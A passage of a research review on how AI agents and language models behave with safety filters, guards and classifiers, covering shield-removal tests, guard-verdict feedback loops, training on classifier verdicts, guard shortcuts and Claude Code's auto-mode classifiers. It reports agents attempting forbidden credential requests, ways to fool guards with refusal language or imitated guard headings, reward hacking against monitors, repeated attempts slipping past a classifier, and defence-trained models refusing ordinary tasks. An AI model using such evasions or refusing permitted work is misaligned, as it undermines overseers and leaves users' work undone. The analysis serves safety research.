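| 4 × 4 | 40.0 | 33.5 | 64 | 40.0 |
| 10 × 10 | 40.0 | 25.9 | 129 | 0.5 |
| 16 × 16 | 40.0 | 17.3 | 165 | 1.0 |
| 24 × 24 | 40.0 | 17.4 | 150 | 0.5 |

A game lasts at most 200 turns, so on the larger maps the agents wasted most of their turns once the mask was gone. They had still learned a good deal about where their units were. On the largest map, they chose a usable unit on roughly a quarter of their turns, while a random order would do so about 0.3% of the time. On every map but the smallest, they also did far better than agents trained without a mask, which hardly ever found a reward. As in the grid tasks, training behind a filter compares well in a removal test when training without one fails.

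The decline was gradual partly because an invalid order wastes only one turn. In Snake, a single move that the shield would have blocked can end the game.

Huang and Ontañón also tried a variant that might reduce this reliance. The agent chose its actions with the mask, but the training update ignored the mask, so reinforcing a successful action also lowered the scores of forbidden actions. These agents performed well with the mask on, although training was less stable and took much longer on the largest map. Huang and Ontañón did not test them with the mask removed.

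*Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms* (Zabounidis, Siegelmann and colleagues, 2026) reports a much more severe collapse. The experiments used Craftax, a survival game with 43 actions, of which only five to eight are usually valid. The masks also excluded some dangerous moves, such as walking into lava. The largest type of agent averaged a return of 45.6 with its mask and −0.9 without access to the true mask. The game deducts 0.1 for each point of health lost, so an agent would get −0.9 by achieving nothing and losing nine points of health. An agent trained without a mask scored 43.9.

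Zabounidis and colleagues traced the failure to the network's internal activity. In a mask-trained agent, the activity when an action was valid correlated at about 0.8 or more with the activity when it was invalid. Training did little to make the network distinguish a staircase from a corridor, because the mask always indicated whether the agent could descend.

The size of the collapse is uncertain. The −0.9 comes from an evaluation that used predicted masks, and agents trained only with true masks had no trained predictor. If an untrained predictor supplied the masks, it may have blocked useful actions and made the agents look more reliant on masks than they were. Huang and Ontañón's agents, which ran with no mask at all, kept between 43% and 84% of their return.

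Training without a mask has its own cost. Early in the game, the agent is never on a staircase, so trying to descend is always a wasted move and training lowers its probability. The reduction carries over to staircases the agent hasn't reached yet, because all situations share the same network. For a simplified policy, Zabounidis and colleagues prove that

π(a | s\*) ≤ e^(−K) / n,

where s\* is the first situation in which action a is valid, n is the number of actions, and K is the total downward push on the action's score so far. In Craftax, the probability of descending when on a staircase fell from about 0.023 to below 0.0001 within 50 million frames, and took more than 100 million to recover.

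Their remedy keeps the mask during training but also trains the network to predict valid actions from its observations. After training, these predictions replace the mask. The training penalizes prediction errors more when they would change what the policy does. The largest agents scored 48.8 with the true mask and 43.2 with their own predictions, about the same as agents trained without a mask. When all actions were weighted equally, the score with predicted masks was only 21.2. The policy still relies on a mask but no longer needs an outside source for it. The method needs correct labels during training, which are available from the rules of a game but not from a fallible safety filter.

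### If the filter always runs

Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues hold that dependence on a filter does no harm while the filter stays on. The theorem about perfect filters supports this view, and so do their own results. With the filter on, the best policy trained with it scored 214.1, compared with 210.3 for the best policy trained without it. Training with the filter also broke the flight limits in only 0.22% of steps, compared with at least 67% without it, which matters if the training uses a real drone. In the Snake experiments, every policy won more than 900 games with the shield on, which also fits this view.

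The argument is reasonable, but it depends on how often the filter is present. If a drone flies without its filter on a fraction f of flights, the policies trained with α = 1 have an average return of 214.1 − 182.9f, while those trained with α = 10 stay at 210.7. The α = 10 policies therefore have the higher average return once f exceeds about 2%. This threshold would be lower if a failed flight could injure someone, because average return doesn't account for injuries.

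A filter can also respond too late. Könighofer and colleagues' shield has no guaranteed limit on its computing time, so they recommend it only where the agent can wait for an answer. In their tests, looking 17 steps ahead always took less than a second, but looking 20 steps ahead sometimes took about three. The calculation grows with the number of other agents and nearby junctions, so the shield is likely to be slowest in crowded places, where a policy that has never learned to avoid collisions depends on it most.

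A filter that runs on time can still be wrong, because its guarantee of safety holds only if its model covers everything the real system might do, as Krasowski and colleagues stress. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues couldn't quite meet this condition with their real drone. The largest error they measured in the model's predictions was 0.127, but they designed the filter for errors of up to 0.052 because the larger ones were outliers. When they trained policies for this drone in a noisy simulator with α = 1, the drone broke its limits in 6.3% of steps with the filter on. They had softened the limits so that the filter could always find an answer, which probably accounts for some of these violations.

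Changing a filter is a milder test than removing it, and the Snake study includes one such change. The agent trained behind the permissive shield played its final games behind the strict one and won 925, the highest total in the study, so tightening the filter did not hurt it. Loosening a filter is riskier because it lets through moves that the policy never learned to avoid. If the agent trained without penalties behind the strict shield were moved to a permissive one, it would probably win between 698 and 906 games, depending on how many of its bad moves the new threshold allowed.

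## Language-model agents that are shown a guard's verdict

Unlike most of the policies in the removal tests, a language-model agent usually sees its filter's output, because the guard returns text that the agent reads before its next attempt.

*OSGuard*, the benchmark for agents that operate computers, uses a typical version of this loop. The agent proposes an action, such as a click. The guard receives the user's instruction, the current screen and the proposed action, and classifies the action as allowed, unrelated to the task, or unsafe. If the action is allowed, it runs. If not, the computer's state stays the same, and the agent receives a short explanation and proposes another action, up to a retry limit.

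This loop doesn't change the agent's weights, so an agent may adjust to its guard during a task but won't carry that adjustment into the next one. Nearly all the studies below, like that of Zhao and colleagues, used models that were already trained, so they show how agents use a verdict, not how agents learn to rely on it.

### What a reason adds to a denial

*LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of explaining a denial by changing only the message and keeping the guard the same. The guard checks each tool call against rules written in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. The agents were five Qwen models with 0.8 to 27 billion parameters, handling simulated customer-service requests for a shop, an airline and a phone company. When a call was denied in some runs, the agent learned only that it had not been executed. In other runs, the agent also learned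 which rule the call broke and got a hint, such as to ask the customer to confirm an exchange.

The agents used the guard's reasons for its denials, but the effect was modest. When the guard gave no reasons, the agents often repeated the same call, and it blocked 983 calls for 620 different actions. When it gave reasons, it blocked 719 calls for 526 actions. The share of denied actions that an agent later carried out properly, after meeting the missing requirement, rose from 5.5% to 9.1% with reasons. Task success rose from 68.9% to 70.9%, a difference that chance could explain.

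A hint about how to satisfy a rule can also help an agent get past the guard without satisfying the rule. Sankar and colleagues limit this danger by having the guard check its own records for the customer's confirmation, so an agent can't pass by claiming that the customer agreed. A guard that judges only the agent's words lacks this protection.

### Forecasts as advice and as a gate

Zhao and colleagues studied guards that predict an action's consequences, comparing three arrangements. In the first, the agent had no forecasts. In the second, it could ask for a forecast about a planned action but was free to ignore it. In the third, a gate checked every eligible action and blocked those with a bad forecast. The agent was then shown the forecast and had to propose a different action.

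Four models served as agents, and by default each also made its own forecasts. They worked in two simulated environments. HarnessAudit has office-style digital workflows with rules about access and privacy, and IS-Bench has household chores. The table shows the HarnessAudit scores, out of 100. Safety adherence starts at 100 and falls with each breach of the rules.

| Agent | Safety, no forecasts | Safety, optional forecasts | Safety, gate | Completion, no forecasts | Completion, optional forecasts | Completion, gate |
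|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 | 73.4 | 85.1 | 83.6 | 84.4 | 82.4 |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 69.5 | 70.1 | 72.2 | 88.1 | 88.2 | 88.2 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4 | 62.5 | 74.5 | 85.7 | 84.2 | 77.3 |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 72.5 | 75.1 | 78.3 | 89.8 | 83.3 | 85.2 |

The gate improved safety for all four agents, though two of them completed noticeably less work. Optional forecasts made little difference on average but lowered Qwen's safety score. Zhao and colleagues repeated the Qwen test twice with other models making the forecasts, and the score fell again, by 5.9 and 4.8 points. Qwen's score without forecasts varied from 76.8 to 78.8 across these comparisons, so a difference of a point or two may be noise.

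On the household chores, the gate raised Gemini's share of runs that were both successful and confirmed safe from 20% to 33%. It lowered that share for the other three by 0.6 to 7.1 percentage points. The gate also made the agents use about six times as much text on the digital workflows and three times as much on the chores.

When forecasts were optional, the agents asked for one in 25% to 47% of the digital workflows. They nearly always changed their planned action afterwards, but only 0% to 20% of the recorded cases went from unsafe to safe.

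### Separating the text from the gate

A gated forecast can stop the agent's action through the gate and change what the agent proposes next through the text. Zhao and colleagues ran perturbation tests to see whether the text's content mattered. The table shows results for Qwen3.5-27B on the digital workflows with four versions of the feedback and with no forecasts.

| Feedback | Text the agent received | Judgement the gate used | Safety adherence | Task completion |
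|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | No gate | 76.8 | 83.6 |
| Normal | Original forecast | Original | 85.1 | 82.4 |
| Irrelevant | Unrelated sentences | Original | 88.6 | 71.9 |
| Full inversion | Reversed forecast | Reversed | 90.1 | 13.7 |
| Sandbox | Result of a trial run | Result of a trial run | 84.7 | 78.3 |

When irrelevant text replaced the explanation, the gate still had the original judgement of whether the action was risky, but the agent no longer learned what was wrong. It might read only that the workspace contained several folders. Safety was 3.5 points higher than with the normal forecast, and completion was 10.5 points lower. Most of Qwen's safety gain therefore seems to come from the gate, while the explanation helped Qwen find an acceptable way to finish the task. Zhao and colleagues conclude that agents don't use forecasts faithfully, but the drop in completion suggests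 that Qwen did use them, mainly to complete tasks.

This test does not fully isolate the effect of the explanation's text, because it also removed a numerical risk score. In at least one recorded run, the gate blocked actions by comparing that score with a threshold, so removing it may have made the gate stricter or more lenient. Another version is a cleaner test because it scrambled key words in the explanation but kept the judgement and the score. Whether a readable explanation makes an agent safer apparently depends on the model, since scrambling raised safety and lowered completion with GLM as the agent but lowered both with Gemini.

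Full inversion is harder to interpret because it reversed the gate as well as the text. The gate then blocked the actions that the predictor rated safe, which are probably most of what a competent agent proposes, and an agent that can't act breaks few rules. This explains how Qwen could score 90.1 for safety while completing almost nothing, and how Gemini could score 100 with a completion score of 4.7. Neither score shows whether the agent relied on the reversed forecast. Reversing only the text or reversing an optional forecast would test that, but all of these tests used a working gate.

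In the sandbox version, the experimenters ran each proposed action in a separate copy of the environment and reported what happened. Replacing forecasts with these results hardly changed safety for Qwen or GLM, but raised it from 72.2 to 82.4 for Gemini. All three models still committed some violations. A sandbox tests one action at a time, and an action that passes can still be part of an unsafe sequence.

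### Verdicts taken as reassurance

In some of their recorded reasoning, the agents treat a low-risk forecast as permission. In one digital workflow, an agent drafted a compliance report and decided to get a forecast before filing it, because filing was irreversible. The forecast gave a risk of zero and listed no violations. The agent cited the score, repeated that the report contained no raw personal data, and filed it. The benchmark's evaluator recorded a breach of an access rule.

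Another agent was appealing the removal of a video. Its forecast also gave a risk of zero, but included stock advice to think of a safer action. The agent dismissed the advice because the risk score was zero, said the appeal met all the conditions, and submitted it unchanged. The evaluator found a violation in that run too, though not necessarily in that step. A third agent published a statement after a zero-risk forecast without checking it again. There was no violation, because the agent had already verified the claims.

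These agents gave zero-risk forecasts more weight than they deserved. When Zhao and colleagues tested the predictors on recorded runs, the predictors often had high overall accuracy but were poor at detecting the risky actions, which were a minority.

These are selected examples, and all three agents had prepared their action before they asked for a forecast, so they might have gone ahead anyway. An agent's written reasoning may also differ from what determined its choice. Qwen's safety fell with optional forecasts, which fits the idea that forecasts reassure agents. A better test would use the same prepared action in every run, show the agent a zero-risk forecast in some runs and no forecast in others, and compare how often it checks further.

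An agent may rely on outside safeguards without seeing a verdict. *Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, 2026) describes a run in which a prompt asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to play an "evil confidant" who ignores security policies. In its reasoning, Claude recognized the trick and rejected the role. It then noted that the tools had their own access controls and decided to "let the access controls handle whether the user has permission". It requested four secret credentials, including a database password. A guard blocked the requests, but other runs in the same study had no guard, and in those the tools would have returned the credentials.

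### Attempts that a guard hides

A guard that blocks every forbidden action makes an agent look safe to anyone who counts only completed harm. Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026), in *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents*, showed this by testing two older open models, Llama 3.1 70B and Mistral 7B, in a simulated bank with a $1,000 limit on each transfer. Software blocked forbidden transfers in one version of the bank, but recorded them and let them through in the other.

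On requests that needed arithmetic first, Llama attempted a forbidden transfer in 82% of the runs with blocking but completed none. Yu and colleagues compare the 82% with a 41% rate of completed violations and attribute the difference to the guard. But the 41% comes from the runs without blocking, so the difference can't measure what the guard prevented. It is also unclear why Llama completed fewer violations without blocking than it attempted with blocking.

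Cartagena and Teixeira provide broader evidence from 17,420 runs of six models. They used prompts designed to get the agents to misuse sensitive records in fields such as medicine, finance and law. Some runs had no guard, some had a guard that silently recorded forbidden calls, and some had one that blocked them and removed personal data from the tools' output. With neutral instructions, blocking reduced the share of runs that leaked personal data by 6 to 31 percentage points, depending on the model, but had no significant effect on how many runs contained a forbidden attempt.

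This is good evidence that a guard can reduce harm while attempts continue, but much weaker evidence that guards fail to deter agents. An agent discovered the guard only when its first forbidden call failed, and by then the run already counted as containing an attempt. The study also could not reliably detect differences smaller than 10 to 13 points. To test deterrence, the experimenters would have to count attempts after the first denial, or tell the agent about the guard in advance. The fall in blocked calls that Sankar and colleagues measured suggests that agents adjust after a denial, at least when they learn the reason.

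Counting attempts can also exaggerate the danger. The guard in *LEANGUARD* stopped 1,702 calls over two sets of runs. In one set of unguarded runs, the agents made at least 33 forbidden calls that changed something. Many of the blocked calls were invalid, such as attempts by phone-company agents to use tools on the customer's own device. A developer therefore needs to know what each blocked call would have done as well as how many were blocked.

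### Feedback that repairs a plan

A hidden instruction usually arrives in the middle of a legitimate task, so refusing the whole task stops the attack but also leaves the user's work undone. *From Risk Classification to Action Plan Remediation* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents TRIAD, a guard framework designed to avoid this. Its guard, Tri-Guard, reads the task, the history and the agent's next planned action, then chooses one of three verdicts. "Proceed" runs the action, "refuse" ends the task, and "update" asks the agent to revise its plan.

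The guard also writes a short analysis of what the user wanted, how the agent reasoned, what the action would do, whether it fits the task, and whether earlier text contained a hidden instruction. After an "update", this analysis goes into the agent's context with an order to treat it "as authoritative". The guard then checks the revised plan, up to three times in all. About 93% of updates needed only one more check.

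To train Tri-Guard, Sun and colleagues collected agents' runs on 5,288 tasks and had GPT-5.4 write the analyses. They did not train the agents. The table shows average results for four agents (Qwen3-32B, Kimi-2.5, Gemini-2.5-Pro and GPT-5.1) under two kinds of prompt injection. The middle row uses the same loop but replaces Tri-Guard with the model it was trained from.

| Guard | Attacks that succeeded | Original tasks completed | Refusals |
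|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 28% | 5% |
| Same model without special training | 5% | 26% | 57% |
| Tri-Guard | 10% | 69% | 20% |

The untrained guard stopped more attacks, but mostly by making agents give up. Tri-Guard let through about twice as many attacks, but agents using it completed more than twice as many of the users' tasks. It also slowed one agent from 1.9 to 7.0 seconds per step.

These gains are large, but they don't show how much of the benefit comes from the content of the feedback. The trained and untrained guards differed in both their verdicts and their explanations. Replacing only Tri-Guard's analysis with unrelated text would separate their effects. *ToolSafe* (2026), an earlier system of the same type, reports that its guard's feedback made an agent's next-word predictions less certain at risky steps. The agent therefore reacted to the message, but any interruption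 might have the same effect.

Sun and colleagues also did not run a removal test in the usual sense. Their only runs without a guard used the original agents. Because the agents' weights never changed, switching Tri-Guard off would return them to their original state, in which 74% of attacks succeed. The agents are safer only while the guard is running, but unlike the shielded Snake agent, they have not become any worse without it.

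Telling the agent to treat the guard's feedback as authoritative creates another weakness. The feedback reaches the agent as text under a heading that names the guardrail system, and an attacker could put the same heading on a web page. An agent that has learned to obey the guard might then obey the page. None of the five attack templates tested imitated the guard, so it is unclear whether such an attack would work.

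### Different guards suit different models

In *RAIL Guard*, Verma, Prasun and Kumar (2026) compared three guard designs on four models. The first decided whether the agent's tool calls could run by judging only what the agent wrote. The second judged each tool call directly. The third also sent its objections to the agent so that the agent could revise its plan. They ran each model through 400 scenarios under each design, and the table shows how often the model carried out an unsafe call.

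| Guard | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.3 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.0% | 16.8% | 8.0% | 9.6% | 10.6% |
| Judges the agent's text | 7.2% | 14.0% | 2.4% | 8.8% | 8.1% |
| Judges each tool call | 5.2% | 13.2% | 6.8% | 5.6% | 7.7% |
| Judges each call and asks for revision | 4.4% | 14.0% | 6.0% | 4.0% | 7.1% |

Judging the text worked best for Claude and had little effect on the other models. Verma and colleagues explain that when Claude refuses in words, it also tends not to make the tool call. A developer who changes the model behind a guard may therefore need to change the guard too.

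Asking agents for revisions did not significantly improve on judging each call. But the agents made only 31 revisions in 1,600 runs, so the comparison was unlikely to detect a benefit. None of the revisions replaced one unsafe call with another. The company that sells RAIL Guard did the study, but the comparison seems fair in that the company reports that its most elaborate design added little. The result conflicts with TRIAD's large gains, probably because every task in TRIAD's tests included an attack, which gave its agents far more plans to repair.

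### A removal test on trained language models

*Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) comes closer to testing whether models learn to rely on a guard. It trained language models with a safety guardrail in their context and then tested them without it. The guardrail was apparently a standing instruction, so the parallel to a guard that returns a verdict on each action is weaker.

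Of the three training methods, GRPO, a common form of reinforcement learning, earned the highest average reward during training, at 0.855, compared with 0.793 and 0.784 for the others. Without the guardrail, the GRPO model was no safer on new prompts than before training, while both of the other models improved. GRPO also used 1,000 training prompts while the others used 30, so the method itself may not explain the difference. As in Snake, though, reward earned with the safeguard in place was a poor guide to behaviour without it.

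## Models trained on a filter's verdicts

A guard's verdicts can also change a model's weights if developers use them as rewards or training labels. The model then learns to behave in line with those verdicts, including any mistaken ones.

### Training a model to suit its classifier

Many chatbots pass each answer through a safety classifier and show a refusal instead if the answer's score is too high. In *Don't Walk the Line*, Ball and Haupt (2026) train the chatbot to work well with its classifier. They argue that rewarding answers just for passing would produce many that barely pass. Classifiers are least reliable near the cutoff, so the system would then show more harmful answers and block more harmless ones. Their argument is plausible, but none of their experiments tests it by training a model that way.

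Their method, Boundary Guidance, rewards answers that are far from the cutoff on either side. Let t be the classifier's estimate of the probability that an answer is unsafe. As t rises, showing the answer becomes less valuable, or at least no more so, and blocking it becomes no less valuable. If the cutoff is where the two options are equally good, the better option is worth least exactly at the cutoff. With a cutoff of 0.5, the reward is

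R = u + |t − 0.5|,

where u is a separate model's rating of how helpful the answer is. The second term is 0.05 for an answer with t = 0.45 and 0.45 for an answer with t = 0.05. It is also 0.45 for an answer with t = 0.95, because the classifier can easily recognise and block that answer.

Ball and Haupt used 7,880 training prompts: 4,000 jailbreaks (attempts to get round a model's safety training), 3,000 ordinary instructions and 880 harmful questions. The model wrote several short answers to each prompt, Llama Guard 2 and the helpfulness model scored them, and GRPO made the higher-scoring answers more likely. GPT-4.1 then graded the system's output, with the classifier on, for harm (0 to 3) and helpfulness (1 to 4). Blocked answers received the lowest grade on both scales. Each cell in the table gives harm, then helpfulness.

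| Reward in training | Qwen2.5 0.5B | Qwen2.5 7B | Gemma 2 9B | Qwen2.5 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 0.27 / 2.13 | 0.19 / 2.72 | 0.07 / 2.63 | 0.14 / 2.77 |
| Helpfulness only | 0.15 / 2.38 | 0.03 / 2.76 | 0.11 / 2.65 | 0.05 / 2.79 |
| Helpfulness and distance from cutoff | 0.17 / 2.26 | 0.04 / 2.75 | 0.04 / 2.66 | 0.03 / 2.71 |
| Distance from cutoff only | 0.01 / 1.40 | 0.03 / 2.75 | 0.01 / 2.67 | 0.05 / 2.80 |
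| Distance, with the direction set by the prompt | 0.27 / 1.88 | 0.29 / 2.48 | 0.16 / 2.41 | 0.27 / 2.52 |

Boundary Guidance made all four systems less harmful without a significant loss of helpfulness. But for the 7B and 14B Qwen models, the helpfulness reward alone, which doesn't use the classifier, did about as well. Adding the classifier's score clearly reduced harm only for Gemma.

The results are also somewhat fragile. Each comes from a single training run, and the one model trained with PPO, another common algorithm, instead of GRPO showed no significant improvement. When Gemini 2.5 Flash regraded the models trained only on distance from the cutoff, harm still fell for all four, but helpfulness fell for every model except the largest.

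With that same reward, the smallest model learned to refuse nearly everything. Refusing is an easy way to get a confident "safe" score, and the reward gave no credit for usefulness.

The last row of the table is the clearest case of a policy that learned to rely on its filter for safety. In this version, the classifier also judged the prompt. When it judged a prompt unsafe, the model received a higher reward for answers with higher unsafe scores, on the theory that blatant answers are easier to block. The number of blocked answers from the 14B model rose from 33 to 305, but the classifier still missed some harmful answers, and the harm grade nearly doubled.

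### If someone replaces the classifier

Ball and Haupt tried two smaller classifiers with the 7B model, but always used the same classifier in training and testing, so they leave open what happens when a model trained with one classifier runs behind another. The choice of classifier affected harm even before any extra training, when the model's harm grade was 0.19 behind Llama Guard 2 and 0.46 and 0.50 behind the smaller classifiers. Training with the smaller classifiers reduced harm to 0.11 and 0.14 but also made the model less helpful.

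Moving the cutoff of the same classifier should do little damage. After Boundary Guidance, at least 97% of answers to every type of prompt scored below 0.1 or above 0.9, so lowering the cutoff from 0.5 to 0.3 would change few verdicts.

Using a different classifier is riskier. Answers that are far from Llama Guard 2's cutoff may be close to the new one's, which would defeat the purpose of the training. The reward also favours an answer with t = 0.95 over one with t = 0.6, although the original classifier blocks both. If a more lenient classifier let such answers through, or if there were no classifier, users would see the worse of the two. A removal test would measure this danger, but the study graded answers only after filtering.

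Ball and Haupt also acknowledge that their reward can encourage answers about which the classifier is confident but wrong. A harmful answer with t = 0.02 earns nearly the maximum reward for distance. A better classifier might block these answers, which would make the system less helpful but safer, but a classifier that made the same errors would still allow them.

### Shortcuts inside guards

Confident mistakes are likely if a guard relies on surface cues, and several studies have found that guards do. Tasawong, Laosaengpha and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcut Learning in Safety*, studied guards that classify users' prompts. They looked for words associated with each label in the guards' training data, using a measure called local mutual information:

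LMI(w, y) = p(w, y) · log[p(y | w) / p(y)]

Here w is a word and y is a label, safe or harmful. The value is high when w is common and appears with y more often than chance would predict. In the training data of WildGuard, a widely used guard, harmless and harmful prompts differed in grammatical form as well as intent, so even function words were associated with a label.

When the researchers raised the share of safe-associated words in 683 harmful prompts, WildGuard missed up to 20 of them and another guard, NemoGuard, missed up to 135. At their usual error rates on that benchmark, WildGuard would miss about 5 and NemoGuard about 40.

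But WildGuard does more than count words. In one benchmark, 36% of the words in harmful prompts were safe-associated and 14% were harm-associated, a mix similar to that of the harmless prompts in WildGuard's training data. WildGuard still caught 91.5% of these harmful prompts. The words also carry some information about harm. Tasawong and colleagues estimated the words' influence by scoring a shuffled version of each prompt, then subtracted that estimate from the original score. Doing this for harm-associated words raised the share of WildGuard's alarms that were correct from 69.2% to 75.0%, but lowered the share of harmful prompts it caught from 93.6% to 86.3%.

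Guards that judge a model's responses have a different shortcut, which is to treat the language of refusal as a sign of safety, whatever else the response contains. Feng, Zang and colleagues (2026), in *When Refusal Looks Safe*, trace it to how developers build the training data. Developers often collect harmless responses from models that refuse harmful requests, and harmful responses from models that comply. In WildGuard's data, all 10,651 refusals of harmful prompts had the label "unharmful", so the guard could learn the shortcut from them.

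In a perturbation test on 282 harmful responses, refusal language changed WildGuard's verdict from harmful to unharmful in 37.7% of cases, compared with 0.7% for unrelated sentences. Two guards trained on data with more varied safe responses changed their verdicts in about 5% of cases with refusal language, little more than with unrelated sentences. This is good evidence that the training data matters, although the guards also differed in other ways. Feng and colleagues cut the average rate of these changes across seven guards from 16.4% to 3.4% by suppressing a small set of internal components, with little effect on the guards' ability to recognise real refusals.

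Ordinary tests can miss such shortcuts. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) trained classifiers to detect harmful requests, jailbreaks and prompt injections from a language model's internal activity, using 105,000 prompts from 18 datasets. With Llama 3.1 8B, the AUROC was 0.996 on new prompts from the same datasets. It fell to 0.912 when Fomin tested on each dataset in turn after training on the others. Across four language models, the drop ranged from 0.080 to 0.165.

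Six of the datasets contained only malicious prompts and five only benign ones, so recognising the dataset was often enough to get the label right. The pneumonia studies had the same problem with hospitals. A separate classifier identified the dataset correctly for 96.6% of prompts. Fomin also found that 28% to 44% of the most influential features in two of the models depended on particular datasets. But switching off 14 such features in the Llama classifier barely changed its AUROC, so Fomin does not claim that they caused the fall. None of seven standard remedies closed the gap.

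Some of the fall may come from how the 0.912 was calculated. It pools scores from many separately trained classifiers, and if one tends to give higher scores than another, the pooled ranking gets worse even if each classifier ranks its own prompts well. But accuracy on individual datasets also varied widely. The same method detected 98.9% of one set of agent attacks when it used Llama's activity and none when it used the smallest Qwen model's.

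*The Illusion of Intent* reports a more severe failure in similar classifiers, whose AUROC fell from 1.0 to below 0.10 after the researchers removed lexical cues. Guessing would give 0.5, so the altered prompts must still have contained cues that misled the classifiers.

### What a model could inherit

Training on a guard's verdicts encourages a model to learn these cues more than the guard's own training did, because a cue that only accompanied the correct label in the guard's training data helps determine the label in its verdicts. Li, Yu and colleagues set the condition for shortcuts that a surface property reveals more about the label than intent does. This is impossible with correct labels but possible with a guard's verdicts. Collecting more verdicts would not help, because they would contain the same error.

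Feng and colleagues reported that WildGuard caught 67% of the harmful responses in their original form but only about 30% with refusal language added. A policy that loses reward only when the guard catches it could therefore avoid more than half of its penalties by adding refusal language and keeping the harmful content.

None of these studies trained a policy on the faulty guards' verdicts, so this kind of inheritance is a prediction. *Guardian-as-an-Advisor* (2026) comes closer with an experiment on training a guard to produce a label and an explanation. One possible reward counted the keywords its output shared with a reference answer, but an output could score highly even when its label contradicted its explanation. The developers instead used a language model to judge whether the whole output was right. Even then, if the harmless training examples resembled those from an earlier stage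 of training, the guard earned nearly perfect rewards but became less accurate on new harmless inputs.

Policies can also find errors that nobody knew the filter had. Saunders, Sastry and colleagues ran an early experiment with a learned action filter in *Trial without Error* (2017), and in one game the agent ended up exploiting the filter's mistakes. Similarly, optimising a language model against a monitor can teach the model to satisfy the monitor without behaving any better.

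### Side effects of defence training

Training on security labels can also damage abilities unrelated to attacks. Li and Zhao (2026), in *The Autonomy Tax*, tested agents built on models that developers had trained to resist prompt injection. The training data were benign and attack examples prepared in advance, so this is evidence about learning from security labels in general, not from a working filter's verdicts.

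The study covered three defences. StruQ uses special markers to separate the user's instructions from outside text. SecAlign trains a model to prefer safe responses to unsafe ones. Meta SecAlign, a later version, puts untrusted text in a separate type of message. The agents attempted 97 ordinary office, banking, travel and messaging tasks, with a limit of ten steps.

| Model | Defence | Valid first action | Finished within ten steps |
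|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | None | 96.9% | 86.6% |
| Llama 3 8B | StruQ | 22.7% | 80.4% |
| Llama 3 8B | SecAlign | 52.6% | 63.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Meta SecAlign | 94.8% | 85.6% |
| Mistral 7B | None | 97.9% | 50.5% |
| Mistral 7B | StruQ | 23.7% | 14.4% |
| Mistral 7B | SecAlign | 53.6% | 1.0% |

The agent's first action is the most informative measure, because the agent has not yet read any outside text that could contain an attack. Models with SecAlign refused to act on nearly half of the tasks, sometimes responding that they could not use tools they had just been given. The agent software treated each refusal as an error and retried, and the Mistral agent often repeated its refusal until it ran out of steps.

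StruQ failed differently. About 70% of its first actions were malformed, possibly because training had made the model worse at using the tool format. Li and Zhao attribute all the damage to shortcuts, but they compare the defended models only with the originals. Comparing them with a model fine-tuned on similar data without attacks would show how much of the damage came from fine-tuning itself.

The Llama agent with StruQ also finished 80.4% of its tasks despite its poor start, so an agent could often recover from an early failure. However, the percentages of finished and timed-out tasks add up to 100% for every agent, which suggests that tasks with wrong answers counted as finished.

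Li and Zhao also report that the defences made models worse at refusing attacks. The original Llama 3 refused 82.7% of 289 attacks, compared with 37.4% after StruQ and 26.7% after SecAlign. But they chose 160 of those attacks because an original model refused them and a defended one did not, and the other 129 because they got past several defended models. This selection largely guarantees the result, so the figures don't show how the defences perform against attacks in general.

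The 61 harmless technical texts in the same test were also chosen to be difficult. Llama 3 with StruQ refused about 70% of them, whether or not they concerned security. With SecAlign, it refused 1 of 30 on general topics and 14 of 31 on security topics. The model seems to have learned a crude cue from StruQ's training and a narrower one from SecAlign's. *Guardian-as-an-Advisor* reported that its guard also became overcautious, flagging more harmless inputs after heavy fine-tuning on labelled examples.

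Meta SecAlign hardly affected performance on ordinary tasks, so defence training does not have to make an agent less capable. Randomising the position of injected text in the training data may have helped, and so may the separate message type, which gives the model a more reliable way to identify untrusted text. Li and Zhao did not test the two separately, and they compared Meta SecAlign with a slightly older version of Llama without the defence.

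## What deployed products feed back to their models

Companies also run agents behind guards in commercial products. Documents from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google show that the models in these products receive their guards' output as text. This alone doesn't show that the models have come to rely on the guards.

### Two filters in Claude Code

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used to ask the user before running most commands. In auto mode, two classifiers do most of the checking. One is the scanner from the opening example, which Anthropic calls a probe. It warns the agent to treat the content as suspect and return to the user's request.

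The other classifier judges actions before they run. Shell commands and web requests generally go through it, but file reads, searches and edits inside the project folder don't. It receives only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that the agent can't argue for a bad action, and removes tool results because they may contain hidden instructions. A fast first stage, told to err towards blocking, answers yes or no, and a second stage reasons in writing about anything the first flagged.

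| Test set | Error measured | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real actions from employees' sessions | Harmless actions blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real actions that exceeded what the user wanted | Dangerous actions allowed | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data | Dangerous actions allowed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The 17% is about nine actions, so the true rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had consented. For example, a user who asks the agent to clean up a proposed code change has not agreed to let it overwrite the project's shared history. A model rewarded for finishing tasks behind this classifier could learn to exploit such errors by taking risky steps whenever the user had said something loosely related.

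When Claude Code blocks an action, it tells the agent so in a tool result, with an instruction to look for a safer path and not to work around the block. According to Anthropic's current documentation, the reason given is usually just the name of a rule, such as "Data Exfiltration". This helps the agent less than the hints in *LEANGUARD* did, both in meeting a requirement and in getting past the guard. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval.

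These limits matter because every new proposal gives the classifier another chance to make a mistake. If each attempt at a forbidden action had an independent 17% chance of passing, at least one of three attempts would pass 43% of the time, and at least one of ten would pass 84% of the time. An agent's successive attempts are probably similar, which would lower these figures, but an agent that learned from each denial could raise them. Claude Code originally ended the run at the limit when no user was present. According to the current documentation, the blocked action doesn't run but the agent keeps working, so it can make more attempts.

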